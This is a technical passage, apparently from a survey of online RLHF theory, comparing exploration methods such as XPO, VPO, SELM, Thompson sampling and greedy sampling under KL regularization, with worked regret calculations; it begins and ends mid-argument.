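A logarithmic rate requires the loss in each round to be at most a constant times the squared error, B² · u². The lemma then applies directly, without Cauchy–Schwarz. With ten features and a constant B, going from 10,000 to a million rounds multiplies the √T bound by 13 and the logarithmic bound by 1.7.

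The KL penalty can make the loss quadratic in the reward error. For example, if two equally good responses have equal reference probability, β = 1, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, the greedy policy picks that one 55% of the time. The policy gives up no reward but incurs a KL penalty of 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 divides the penalty by four, to 0.00125. Without a KL penalty, the learner picks the response with the higher estimate, so it can lose almost 0.2 in reward from an error of 0.2, and almost 0.1 from an error of 0.1. Wu and colleagues prove that the regularized loss is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error, where the average is taken under a policy that is optimal for some reward function between the estimate and the truth.

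Lee and colleagues obtain both rates from one analysis of their preference model. They show that any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, makes the loss quadratic in the error. Without that curvature, their argument leaves a linear term. The lemma counts the pairs the learner drew, while regret averages over all the pairs it might have drawn, so they also show that the two totals stay close with high probability.

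The two bounds grow as d⁴(log T)² and d²√T · log T. The logarithmic bound has a second factor of log T because B² also grows slowly with T. If there are ten features and all other factors are 1, neither bound falls below T until about two million rounds. Before that, both allow an average loss of at least 1 per round, so we can infer little from the logarithmic rate about a project with a few hundred thousand comparisons.

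### The eluder dimension and coverability

The elliptical potential lemma applies only to linear rewards. For other reward classes, theorists use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, apply it to reward differences because comparisons reveal only those differences. A new pair depends on earlier pairs at scale ε if any two reward functions whose squared disagreements on the earlier pairs total at most ε² also disagree by at most ε on the new pair. Otherwise the new pair is independent, and the learner can still be wrong about it after fitting the earlier pairs. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it, at one common scale no smaller than ε.

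Wu and colleagues use a version closer to the lemma. For each new pair, they find the two reward functions with the largest ratio of disagreement on that pair to disagreement on past pairs. They square this ratio, cap it at 1, and sum the results over the worst possible sequence of T pairs. For linear rewards, this total is about d log T. Their regret bound multiplies it by another logarithm of T, so they get the "log T" in their headline result by treating the eluder dimension as a constant. Lee and colleagues list the same result as (log T)² for their own preference model.

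A class can be easy to fit and still have a very large eluder dimension. For example, a prompt might have a million possible responses, and the class might contain a million reward functions that each give a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to all the others. The logarithm of the class size is only 13.8, so the error on past data shrinks quickly. But finding that a thousand responses have a reward of 0 reveals almost nothing about the next one, and the eluder dimension is about a million. Wu and Sun list linear functions, generalized linear models and functions in certain kernel spaces as classes with a small eluder dimension, but they don't list neural networks.

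Coverability, the best coverage that any single data distribution could give to every policy in the class, leads to a similar limit. Say the distribution μ achieves it with constant C. For each response, the proof adds up over the rounds

π_t(response) · π_t(response) / (total probability of the response under earlier policies).

The first factor is at most C · μ(response). Except in the rounds before the response has built up much probability, the remaining ratios sum like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows as log T. Since μ sums to 1 over all responses, the total is of order C log T. Xie and colleagues combine the coverage terms of all rounds into one number, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, and show that it is at most of this order if the comparison partner always comes from the same policy.

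Unlike the eluder dimension, coverability depends on the KL penalty, because the penalty restricts which policies the class contains. Suppose the reference policy in the example with a million responses produces all of them equally often. With β = 0.05, the best policy for each candidate gives its one good response 99.8% of the time, and coverability is about a million. With β = 1, no policy gives any response more than 2.7 times its reference probability, so coverability is at most 2.7, but even the best policy gives the good response less than three times in a million.

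### Past policies as comparison partners

So far the mixture has only described data the learner already has. The learner can also sample pairs from the mixture, and these differ from the pairs in the pool.

Suppose the first policy always answers in prose, the second always answers in verse, and both responses in each pair come from the current policy. Half of the pooled responses are in prose and half are in verse, but no pair contains both, so the comparisons provide no information about whether verse is preferred to prose. If each response from the second policy is instead compared with one drawn from an equal mixture of both policies, half of the new comparisons are between verse and prose.

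XPO (exploratory preference optimization), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, normally draws the comparison partner from the reference policy. Its theory also allows drawing the partner from the uniform mixture over all policies so far, including the current one. The guarantee is then less concrete, because it depends on the sequential extrapolation coefficient, and the coverability bound on that coefficient is proved only for a partner drawn from a fixed policy.

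Wu and Sun use a single older policy, the one from the previous round. Their learner adds random noise to its estimates, computes the best policy for the noisy estimates, and pairs a response from it with one from the older policy. One reason is practical, since two responses from the same policy become more alike as it becomes more deterministic, which makes comparing them less useful. The other is that the proof needs the noise to sometimes make the learner optimistic about the new policy relative to the older one, and this argument works only if the older policy doesn't depend on the same noise.

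Using the previous policy as the partner also simplifies the regret calculation. Wu and Sun count the regret of both responses, whereas Wu and colleagues ignore the partner's. Since each policy is the current policy in one round and the partner in the next, the total is about twice the regret of the current policies alone. A partner drawn from the full mixture would differ more from the current policy, but it would also bring back the poor responses of early rounds.

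The proven regret bound is of order √T for linear problems, without a KL penalty. It covers only this scheme and doesn't show that on-policy pairs would do worse. Late in training, two successive policies can be nearly identical, and a pair drawn from them then has the same weakness as an on-policy pair.

Their learner sends such a pair to an annotator only if two reward models, drawn at random from its current uncertainty, differ on average by more than a threshold in the reward difference they predict. A lower threshold reduces regret but requires more labels. Ignoring constants, over T = 10,000 rounds, requesting a label every round gives a regret of about 100, while requesting only 100 labels gives a regret of about 1,000. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues showing that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on T.

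### The mixture as the final policy

A regret bound covers the whole sequence of policies, but a developer releases only one. The standard solution is to release the uniform mixture of the sequence. A policy picked uniformly at random from the sequence has an expected shortfall of Regret(T)/T. Because the KL penalty is convex, the mixture scores at least as well on the objective J as its members do on average.

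The algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs in stages. Each stage returns the uniform mixture over its policies, and the next stage uses that mixture as its comparison partner. If win probabilities are linear in d features, the win rate of a stage's mixture against that stage's partner is about √(d/T) below the best policy's, ignoring logarithms and a term for the KL penalty.

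The mixture gives the first policy as much weight as the last, so it performs worse than the last policy if the policies steadily improve. If the shortfall in round t is 1/√t, the average over 10,000 rounds is about twice the final value. If it is 1/t, the average is about ten times the final value. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, because a large error can come late. XPO returns the best policy in the sequence, which is never worse than the average. The developer has to identify that policy, and Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data.

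### What no mixture contains

The probability of a response under the mixture is the average of its probabilities under the past policies. If every past policy produces a response once in a billion samples, so does the mixture, however many policies it includes. With one draw per round, the learner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing that response over 10,000 rounds. The mixture can still produce responses that an early policy produced and later ones dropped, but it can't produce any that were impossible under every past policy.

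The elliptical potential lemma cannot be used to detect such an omission. When the learner in the earlier two-option example is stuck on option 1, its estimate for that option becomes more accurate, new data add almost no information, and the sum of u² stays small, but its regret keeps growing at a constant rate.

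## The case that greedy sampling fails

A greedy learner can get stuck because its own policy determines which responses the annotator sees. If the policy never produces a particular good response, annotators never compare that response with others, and the estimate of its reward never improves. Xie and colleagues argue that this matters most when developers want a model to do something new. Checking a proof is often much easier than writing one, so annotators could in principle guide a model past what people can produce themselves. But the model has to write a correct proof before anyone can approve it, and it may be very unlikely to do so by chance.

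### A better response that never comes up

Xie and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and two responses. Response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 1/2. The reference policy produces A with probability exp(−1/(8β)) and otherwise produces B. With β = 0.02, it produces A about once in 518 samples. The learner has only two candidate policies, the reference policy and the optimal one.

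A is worth finding despite the KL penalty. A policy that always gives A incurs a penalty of β · log(518), which is 1/8, so it scores 7/8 on the objective J. The reference policy incurs no penalty but scores only about 1/2.

The learner uses online DPO. In each round, it samples both responses from its current policy, adds the annotator's choice to the data, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. It starts from the reference policy, so there is a 99.6% probability that the annotator has to choose between two copies of B in the first round.

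The DPO loss depends on the difference between the rewards that a policy implies for the winner and the loser. For two identical responses, this difference is zero under every policy, so both candidate policies have a loss of log 2 and fit equally well. The learner can keep the reference policy, and the second round is then just like the first. The chance that A never appears in 259 rounds is about 37%.

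In general, Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does. This number grows very quickly:

| β | How often the reference policy produces A | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

In the proof, the learner breaks every tie in favor of the reference policy. If it broke the first tie the other way, it would switch to the optimal policy immediately. But this tie-breaking assumption is reasonable for a language model trained by gradient descent. The DPO loss has zero gradient on a pair of identical responses, so a model that starts at the reference policy stays there.

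The exponential growth also depends on the example making A rarer as β shrinks. With a fixed reference policy, the wait for the first A would be the same for every β. β determines how rare a response can be and still be worth finding. A response with an advantage of 1/2 over the alternative can be worth its KL penalty even if the reference policy produces it with probability exp(−1/(2β)). For β = 0.01, that is about once in 5 · 10²¹ samples. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02. The comparison is loose because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

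### Why on-policy sampling and better fitting don't help

Several experimental papers have suggested that offline DPO performs worse than standard RLHF because it lacks on-policy data. Xie and colleagues describe a different problem in their example, where the learner samples on-policy in every round and still fails because the current policy is the reference policy and almost never produces A. The same argument applies to offline DPO, and to iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs from each policy before updating it.

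A better fit to the same data can't help either. Every comparison pairs B with itself, so the feature differences and the information matrix are all zero. A larger reward model or a separate reinforcement learning step would have nothing more to learn from. Pessimism would make things worse, since it would subtract a large margin from A's estimated reward.

The example matters in practice only if real reference policies cover good responses poorly. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue that they do. They cite an earlier RLHF project in which the average density ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

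These figures compare the probabilities of exact texts, though, and a long reply can be worded in a great many ways. A policy might often explain the tides with a concrete example and still almost never produce any particular wording. So the figures are strong evidence that density ratios are large, but weaker evidence that the reference policy misses whole kinds of response.

### Optimism

The standard remedy is to act on the most favorable reward function still consistent with the data. The learner gets a high reward if that function is right, and the new comparisons reveal the mistake if it is wrong. Either way, the learner doesn't keep collecting comparisons on a response whose reward it has already estimated well.

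Researchers define "consistent with the data" in several ways. Li and Yan describe optimism as a constrained problem in which the learner considers all reward functions whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the maximum, and picks the one whose best policy has the highest score. Ye and colleagues define a similar set, called a version space, which contains every candidate whose predicted win probabilities on the dataset's pairs are close to those of the maximum-likelihood fit. A pessimistic learner assumes that the worst member of such a set is the true reward function, while an optimistic learner assumes the best is.

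Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a learner that simply looked for high rewards could rate A and B equally highly and keep the reference policy. Optimism must therefore apply to rewards relative to a fixed benchmark.

Suppose the benchmark is B, with its reward set to 0, and the learner knows that A's reward is between −1 and 1. Comparing B with itself gives the learner no evidence about A, so the most favorable assumption is that A's reward is 1. With β = 0.02, the best policy for that reward function almost always gives A. If the learner draws the comparison partner from the reference policy, nearly every new comparison is between A and B. A wins about 62% of them, and after 100 comparisons the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.2, which is small enough to detect the true difference of 0.5. If A were worse than B by 0.5, it would lose 62% of the comparisons,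 and the learner would drop it after perhaps a hundred poor responses.

The choice of partner matters because if both responses came from the optimistic policy, the annotator would compare A with A and the learner would again learn nothing.

### How XPO works

XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, builds optimism into DPO. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy π that minimizes

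α · (sum over past partners of log π(partner)) + DPO loss,

where the DPO loss is

−sum over comparisons of log σ(β log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))).

The DPO loss is lower when the policy agrees with the annotators' choices. The first term is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. Because the learner minimizes the total, the bonus favors policies that give low probability to the partners, which are typical responses from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues describe the bonus as a one-line change to online DPO.

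It isn't obvious that this has anything to do with optimism, since the bonus doesn't mention reward. The connection comes from the closed form of the optimal policy. If π is optimal for a reward function r, then for every response

V = r(response) − β · log(π(response) / π_ref(response)),

where V is the best score on J that any policy can achieve under r. The right-hand side is the same for every response, so we can average it over responses from the reference policy. If we set the zero point so that those responses have an average reward of 0, this leaves

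V = −β · (average of log π(response) − log π_ref(response)).

Because the reference probabilities are fixed, lowering π's probability for typical reference responses raises V, the achievable score implied by the policy. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favors one with a higher V.

In the example with β = 0.02, the log-probability of B is −0.002 under the reference policy and about −18.8 under the optimal one. The optimal policy implies a V that is higher by 0.02 · 18.8, or 0.375. If the first round compares B with B, the two policies have the same DPO loss, so any positive α makes XPO switch to the optimal policy in round two. Online DPO has about a 37% chance of still using the reference policy after 259 rounds.

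As comparisons accumulate, a policy that overrates A has a higher DPO loss. In the theory, α is proportional to 1/√T, so with more total rounds, less evidence per round is enough to outweigh the bonus.

### What XPO guarantees

The theorem assumes that the optimal policy is among the N candidates and that the density ratio between any candidate and the reference policy is between exp(−V_max/β) and exp(V_max/β). With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

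(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(NT/δ) · (log T)² / T).

C_cov, the coverability of the policy class, is the coverage that the best possible data distribution would provide. Ignoring other factors, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows as C_cov/ε².

Bounds for methods without deliberate exploration depend on how well the reference policy covers the candidates. The simplest ones use the largest density ratio in place of coverability, C_cov. In the two-response example with β = 0.01, that ratio is 268,000, while coverability is at most 2 because there are only two responses. The density-ratio bound on the number of comparisons is therefore about 134,000 times as large, all else being equal.

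The bound also has no explicit factor of exp(1/β), so a developer can use a smaller β when more rounds are available and get a guarantee on the plain reward without the KL penalty.

However, coverability can be large too. In the earlier example, where any one of a million responses might be the only good one, coverability is about a million when β = 0.05. Optimism makes the learner try new responses, but it still has to try a large share of the million if each trial provides no information about the rest. Xie and colleagues bound coverability in general by exp(V_max/β) and by the number of possible responses, but both bounds are too large to be useful for a language model. XPO's advantage depends on coverability being far smaller than these bounds, for instance because the candidate policies are similar to one another.

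### Other ways to explore

Xiong and colleagues, who explore only through the second response, call the greedy policy the main agent and the policy behind the second response the enhancer. The enhancer is the policy whose average features differ from the main agent's in the directions that past comparisons cover least. To keep it close to the main agent, they require that β times its KL divergence from the main agent be no more than the uncertainty it would explore. They show that, with high probability, the optimal policy always meets this requirement. Since the enhancer is the most uncertain policy allowed, the optimal policy is then at least as well understood relative to the main agent.

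With d features, this method finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward gaps. For ten features, a maximum reward gap of 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 260,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee does not depend on what any existing dataset covers. Xiong and colleagues also analyze a simpler version that uses the reference policy as the partner, but it needs offline data that already cover the difference between the optimal policy and the reference policy.

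Other methods add a bonus for high achievable value, as XPO does. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, introduce VPO, which chooses the reward function that maximizes

log-likelihood + α · (best achievable score under that reward function).

VPO constrains the average reward under a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero, which stops the learner from inflating every reward at once. With the same algebra as above, the objective becomes the DPO loss plus a term that lowers the probability of responses from the calibration policy. Reversing the sign of α gives a pessimistic method for offline data. Unlike XPO, VPO draws both responses from the current policy.

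*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SELM, which starts from a similar intuition. Two reward models can fit the observed comparisons equally well but disagree about responses that nobody has compared. SELM favors the one with the higher maximum reward, so that the policy tries the response that attains it. Its final objective is again the DPO loss with a term that lowers the probability of reference responses. In practice, SELM runs for a few iterations, and each iteration's policy becomes the reference policy for the next. A later version of the paper adds a sample complexity result, using the proof technique of Xie and colleagues.

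This term works against DPO's usual KL penalty, but the two use different divergences. The term increases KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is large when the new policy rarely gives responses that the reference policy often gives. The penalty in J limits KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The bonus takes probability away from familiar responses but doesn't determine which unfamiliar ones receive it. In a language model, some of that probability could go to nonsense, and the learner would then use comparisons to find out that those responses are bad.

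Thompson sampling explores through randomness instead of a bonus. In each round, the learner draws a reward function from its posterior, the distribution over reward functions that remain plausible given the data, and follows the best policy for that draw. Where data are scarce, the draws vary widely, so some will favor a neglected response. Wu and Sun's method, described earlier, works similarly by adding noise to the estimates.

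Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply the idea to tasks with many steps. Their learner draws a function that estimates the total future reward of each action, acts greedily on it, and compares the result with a response from the previous round's policy. They prove a regret bound that grows as √T, without a KL penalty and assuming that the true function comes from a known prior distribution. The bound also grows in proportion to a constant κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry model, κ must be at least 4 because the logistic slope is never above 1/4, though Feng and Fu give it as 2. If rewards can differ by as much as 5, κ is about 150.

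The guarantees, without constants and logarithms, compare as follows:

| Method | Second response comes from | Guarantee | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference policy | Shortfall of √(C_cov/T) | In R_max |
| Main agent and enhancer (Xiong and colleagues) | Policy chosen for its uncertainty | Shortfall of ε after d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons | In the largest reward gap, through γ |
| VPO | Current policy | Regret of √(dT) | In the reward scale and in 1/β |
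| Thompson sampling (Feng and Fu) | Previous round's policy | Regret of √(dT), with d a measure of the function class | In the largest reward gap, through κ |

VPO's regret bound includes a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. With C = 1, the factor is about 163,000 for β = 0.1 and 4 · 10²² for β = 0.02. Greedy sampling has the same kind of dependence on 1/β in the two-response example. Xie and colleagues point out that their own bound avoids it. Li and Yan later gave an example in which VPO itself stays stuck for exponentially long, which shows that the problem is not just a loose proof.

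### The cost of exploring

Optimism, like pessimism, is hard to implement with neural networks because they have no explicit formula for the margin of error. Mei and colleagues designed VPO to avoid estimating that margin. Xiong and colleagues concede that the lack of a formula makes their enhancer hard to choose, and Feng and Fu say the posterior is their computational bottleneck.

Developers replace the enhancer with rough substitutes. Xiong and colleagues mention pairing models from different stages of training, as Anthropic did for Claude, and changing the sampling temperature, as Meta did for Llama 2. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the current policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. These substitutes produce more varied pairs, but they don't solve the problem in the two-response example. Best-of-8 sampling can make A at most eight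 times as likely, and with β = 0.01 the reference policy produces A only once in 268,000 samples. The KL divergence between the best-of-8 policy and the policy it samples from is at most 1.2.

More recent work tries to calculate the uncertainty from the data. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that earlier bonuses rely on averages over the policy's own responses, which are hard to estimate from limited comparisons. A policy can then abandon a promising kind of response after a few unlucky results. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by averaging a frozen language model's internal activations over the response's tokens and projecting the average onto fewer features. It gives a larger bonus to pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered by past comparisons, using essentially the formula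 for linear rewards.

DEPO takes little compute, but its practical version departs from the theory. In theory, the margin of error shrinks as data accumulate. In practice, DEPO rescales it so that a typical bonus stays about the same size in every round, so the bonus measures only how familiar a pair is relative to others. The analysis also assumes that the feature differences are diverse for every pair of policies the algorithm can reach, which comes close to assuming the coverage that exploration is supposed to provide. In the two-response example, the reference policy paired with itself barely satisfies this condition. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF (2026)* keeps the explicit bonus, extends it to penalties other than the KL divergence, and compares each new policy with the previous one.

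Optimism also doesn't prevent a wide reward range from increasing the number of comparisons needed. XPO's error bound has a factor of exp(2R_max), so the number of comparisons grows as exp(4R_max), which is about 55 when R_max is 1 and about 485 million when it is 5. A later line of work avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in win probabilities instead of rewards, so its guarantee bounds a different quantity.

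XPO's objective isn't convex, even for a simple policy class whose log-probabilities are linear in the features apart from normalization. Gradient descent might therefore settle on a suboptimal policy, while the theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum. The exploration bonus causes the non-convexity, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to become harder as β approaches zero, where their case for exploration is strongest. The objective becomes convex once β exceeds roughly R_max, but their example of greedy sampling failing requires β below 0.087.

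## The case that greedy sampling suffices under KL regularization

In the two-response example of Xie and colleagues, greedy sampling gets stuck because the reference policy almost never produces the better response. Wu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) prove that under the same KL-regularized objective, the regret of greedy sampling grows only as log T. The two results are compatible because the log T is multiplied by a factor of about exp(1/β), which is larger than the number of rounds for which the learner in the example stays stuck.

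### The algorithm

The learner of Wu and colleagues begins with the reference policy as its current policy. Each round has four steps:

1. For a new prompt, the learner draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.
2. An annotator picks the better response.
3. The learner refits the reward model by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
4. The learner adopts the policy that would be optimal if the new reward estimate were exactly right.

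Greedy sampling never adds a bonus for uncertainty. XPO, the optimistic algorithm of Xie and colleagues, pairs responses in the same way, so the two differ mainly in XPO's exploration bonus. The theorem assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of N candidates.

The greedy policy supplies only one option in each pair. The reference policy supplies the other, so annotators keep seeing whatever the reference policy can produce. In the earlier two-option example with β = 0.05, the greedy policy almost never picks the underrated option. But if the reference policy picks both options equally often, it supplies the underrated one in half of all rounds, and the learner soon corrects its mistake.

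### Why the learner never abandons a response

The proof rests on a short lemma. Take any reward function f with values between 0 and 1, and let π_f be its optimal policy. By the closed form given earlier, π_f multiplies each reference probability by exp(f(response)/β) / Z. The factor exp(f/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of this factor over responses from the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

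exp(−1/β) ≤ π_f(response) / π_ref(response) ≤ exp(1/β).

With β = 1, every candidate policy produces each response between 0.37 and 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does. If the reference policy produces a response once in 100 samples, every greedy policy produces it at least once in 272 samples, even if the response has lost most of its earlier comparisons. Without a KL penalty, the greedy policy could stop producing it altogether.

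The upper limit matters as much as the lower one because it prevents the best policy from relying heavily on a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces, so the learner loses little by missing such a response. In the earlier example with a million equally likely responses, only one of which is good, the learner gains almost nothing by finding the good response, since the best policy for β = 1 scores only 0.0000017 higher on J than the reference policy.

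The lemma requires the estimated rewards to be bounded, as well as the true ones. If they can differ by up to R_max, the factor becomes exp(R_max/β). Without a bound, the lemma fails after one comparison, because the maximum-likelihood gap between winner and loser is infinite and the greedy policy never produces the loser again. Neural reward models have no built-in bound, so a developer who wants this guarantee has to impose one.

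### From squared errors to logarithmic regret

As explained earlier, the KL penalty is strongly convex, which makes the loss quadratic in the reward error. For a precise bound, we can substitute the closed form of the optimal policy into J, which gives, for any policy π,

J(π_opt) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Let e be the estimated reward minus the true reward, and let π_s be the optimal policy for the true reward plus s · e. As s goes from 0 to 1, π_s moves from the optimal policy to the greedy one. The greedy policy's shortfall is then at most

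(1/(2β)) · (largest variance of e under any π_s).

Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound without the factor of 1/2. Shifting every reward estimate by the same amount doesn't change the variance, which matters because comparisons can't detect such a shift. The variance is also at most the average squared error in the reward difference between a response from π_s and one from any other policy we choose. Wu and colleagues use the reference policy.

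The learner doesn't draw responses from π_s, though. It draws them from the current greedy policy. Both policies are within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy, so replacing one with the other raises the bound by at most exp(2/β). The average is now over exactly the kind of pair that the learner draws next. As in the general regret argument, the squared errors on such pairs add up to at most the eluder dimension times a logarithm. The result is

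Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · (eluder dimension) · log(NT/δ).

The theorem states an exponential factor of exp(1/β), but the proof gives the larger factor exp(2/β). A small change to the proof gives the stated factor. We can compare π_s with the current greedy policy instead of the reference policy, and then replace π_s with the reference policy. The pair again has one response from each of the policies that the learner uses, but this takes only one replacement, which contributes a factor of exp(1/β). The constant in front of the eluder dimension falls from 80 to 30 for β = 1, and from about 1,190 to 160 for β = 0.5.

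The revised argument also shows that the exponential factor measures how much more often an optimal policy can produce a response than the reference policy does. The lemma caps this ratio at exp(1/β), but it can be much smaller. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses, the ratio is at most 2 for every β. The factor is exponential only when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that a good policy would favor.

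We can also remove the eluder dimension from the bound. The reference policy supplied one response in every earlier pair, so the pooled data cover that policy. The average squared error on those data shrinks as 1/t, and the same replacement turns this error into a bound on the loss in round t. Summing 1/t over the rounds gives a second factor of log T in place of the eluder dimension. The resulting bound is far tighter for the class with a million responses, whose eluder dimension is about a million.

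### What optimism buys

Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty was not new. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, had shown that the penalty can reduce the number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Their method collects data in two stages and needs, ignoring constants,

max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · log N

samples, where D measures how well the reference policy covers the alternatives. For small enough ε, the second term is larger and coverage no longer matters. But if β = 0.1 and D = 100, this happens only when ε is below 0.00001. They also prove a lower bound of order log N/(βε) for small ε, so the 1/ε rate is the best possible.

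Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) then obtained log T regret with an optimism bonus in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. According to Wu and colleagues, that analysis assumes the learner observes noisy rewards directly. Wu and colleagues work with comparisons and remove the bonus, but their regret bound includes the exponential factor.

The bonus avoids that factor because, with high probability, the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward for every response, so e is never negative. As s goes from 0 to 1, π_s then shifts probability toward the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error is highest at s = 1, under the learner's own policy. The learner already samples from that policy, so the proof doesn't have to replace it with another.

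A greedy learner can also underestimate a response. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, β = 0.1, and their true rewards are 1 and 0.5, but the learner estimates A's reward as 0. The greedy policy then produces A 0.7% of the time, while the optimal policy produces it 99.3% of the time, about 148 times as often. The learner therefore gets little information about A from its own samples. If it had overestimated A instead, it would sample A often and discover the error. In this example, the comparison response solves the problem because it comes from the reference policy, which produces A half the time. When the reference policy rarely produces A, neither response in the pair provides much information about it.

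Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor is necessary. An example from Xie and colleagues largely answers this for Wu and colleagues' own algorithm. While the greedy policy is still the reference policy, the algorithm draws both responses from the reference policy, as in online DPO. If ties between reward functions go to the one that keeps the reference policy, the learner can stay stuck for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds and lose at least 1/8 in each. So the regret must grow exponentially in 1/β in the worst case, though the exponent could be smaller than the one in the theorem.

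### The offline counterpart

The lemma also applies to comparisons that developers collected before training. In that setting, the learner fits the reward model once and adopts the optimal policy for the estimate, without pessimism. Wu and colleagues prove that its shortfall is at most ε if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε.

C measures how well the dataset covers pairs drawn from the reference policy. It equals 1 if both responses in every pair come from that policy. With C = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 222,000 comparisons for β = 1 and 3.3 million for β = 0.5.

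Wu and colleagues call this condition single-policy coverage. The single policy in that term is usually the best policy, but here it is the reference policy, and the lemma extends the coverage to every candidate optimum. The result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' example of maximum likelihood failing without pessimism, because that example has no KL penalty and all but one of its comparisons are between the same two responses.

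The offline theorem shows that, for any fixed β, pairs drawn only from the reference policy already give the 1/ε rate. The log T regret in the online theorem therefore mostly reflects the KL penalty, which keeps every candidate optimum within a fixed factor of the reference policy. It is not evidence that the greedy policy collects especially useful data. For data from a fixed policy, the lower bound of Kim and colleagues includes a coverage term that grows exponentially in 1/β, so the exponential dependence cannot be avoided.

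### The simulation

Wu and colleagues also compared greedy sampling with optimism on artificial data. The prompts were random vectors of five numbers, as were the six fixed responses the learner chose from. A random 5-by-5 matrix determined the true reward of each response to each prompt. The optimistic learner added a bonus, weighted by 0.3 or 0.5, for responses that earlier comparisons covered poorly. A weight of zero gives greedy sampling. Both learners drew the second response in each comparison from the reference policy, and β was 1.

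Averaged over five runs, regret grew similarly for all the learners, but it was slightly higher for greedy sampling in later rounds. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger constant in the greedy bound. They also ran greedy sampling alone with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, and report that it converged in both cases.

These settings make exploration easy. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, and the reference policy picks the six responses equally often. The greedy policy then gives even the lowest-rated response at least 7% of the probability for β = 1, and 1% for β = 1/3. With β = 0.1, its share could fall to about 1 in 110,000. (As the appendix describes the setup, the rewards would average about 3, so the greedy policy may have been less random than these figures suggest.)

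Testing the exponential factor would require a good response that the reference policy almost never produces, and a β small enough to make that response worth finding. Repeating the simulation with a smaller β wouldn't be enough, because with a uniform reference policy each response would still be the comparison partner in a sixth of all rounds.

### Replacing the exponential factor with feature diversity

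Wu and colleagues also extend their result to preferences that no reward function can represent, such as the cycles described earlier. There may then be no best response, so the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that at least breaks even against any opponent once both sides' penalties are counted. The greedy learner estimates the win probabilities and adopts the equilibrium policy for its estimate. Its regret again grows as log T, whereas the earlier result of Ye and colleagues implied √T. But the proof introduces a factor of exp(9/β). For β = 1, the constant in front of the eluder dimension is about 130,000, compared with 80 in the Bradley-Terry case.

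Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor for a model in which

P(A beats B) = μ(φ_A · Θφ_B).

Here φ_A and φ_B are the feature vectors of the two responses, and μ is a function such as the logistic. Θ is a d-by-d matrix that changes sign when we swap its rows and columns, so the win probabilities of A and B add up to 1. This model can represent a cycle with just two features. If three responses sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1 and the nonzero entries of Θ are 1 and −1, each response beats the next about 70% of the time. Linear Bradley-Terry rewards are a special case if one feature is constant.

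The key step is another quadratic bound on the loss. Let X be the amount by which the greedy policy falls short of breaking even against its toughest opponent. If the opponent used the greedy policy too, the errors in Θ would have no first-order effect on the average, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of each error. So a first-order loss arises only to the extent that the toughest opponent differs from the greedy policy. A strongly convex penalty limits this difference to a constant times √X. If ε is the typical error, the result has the form

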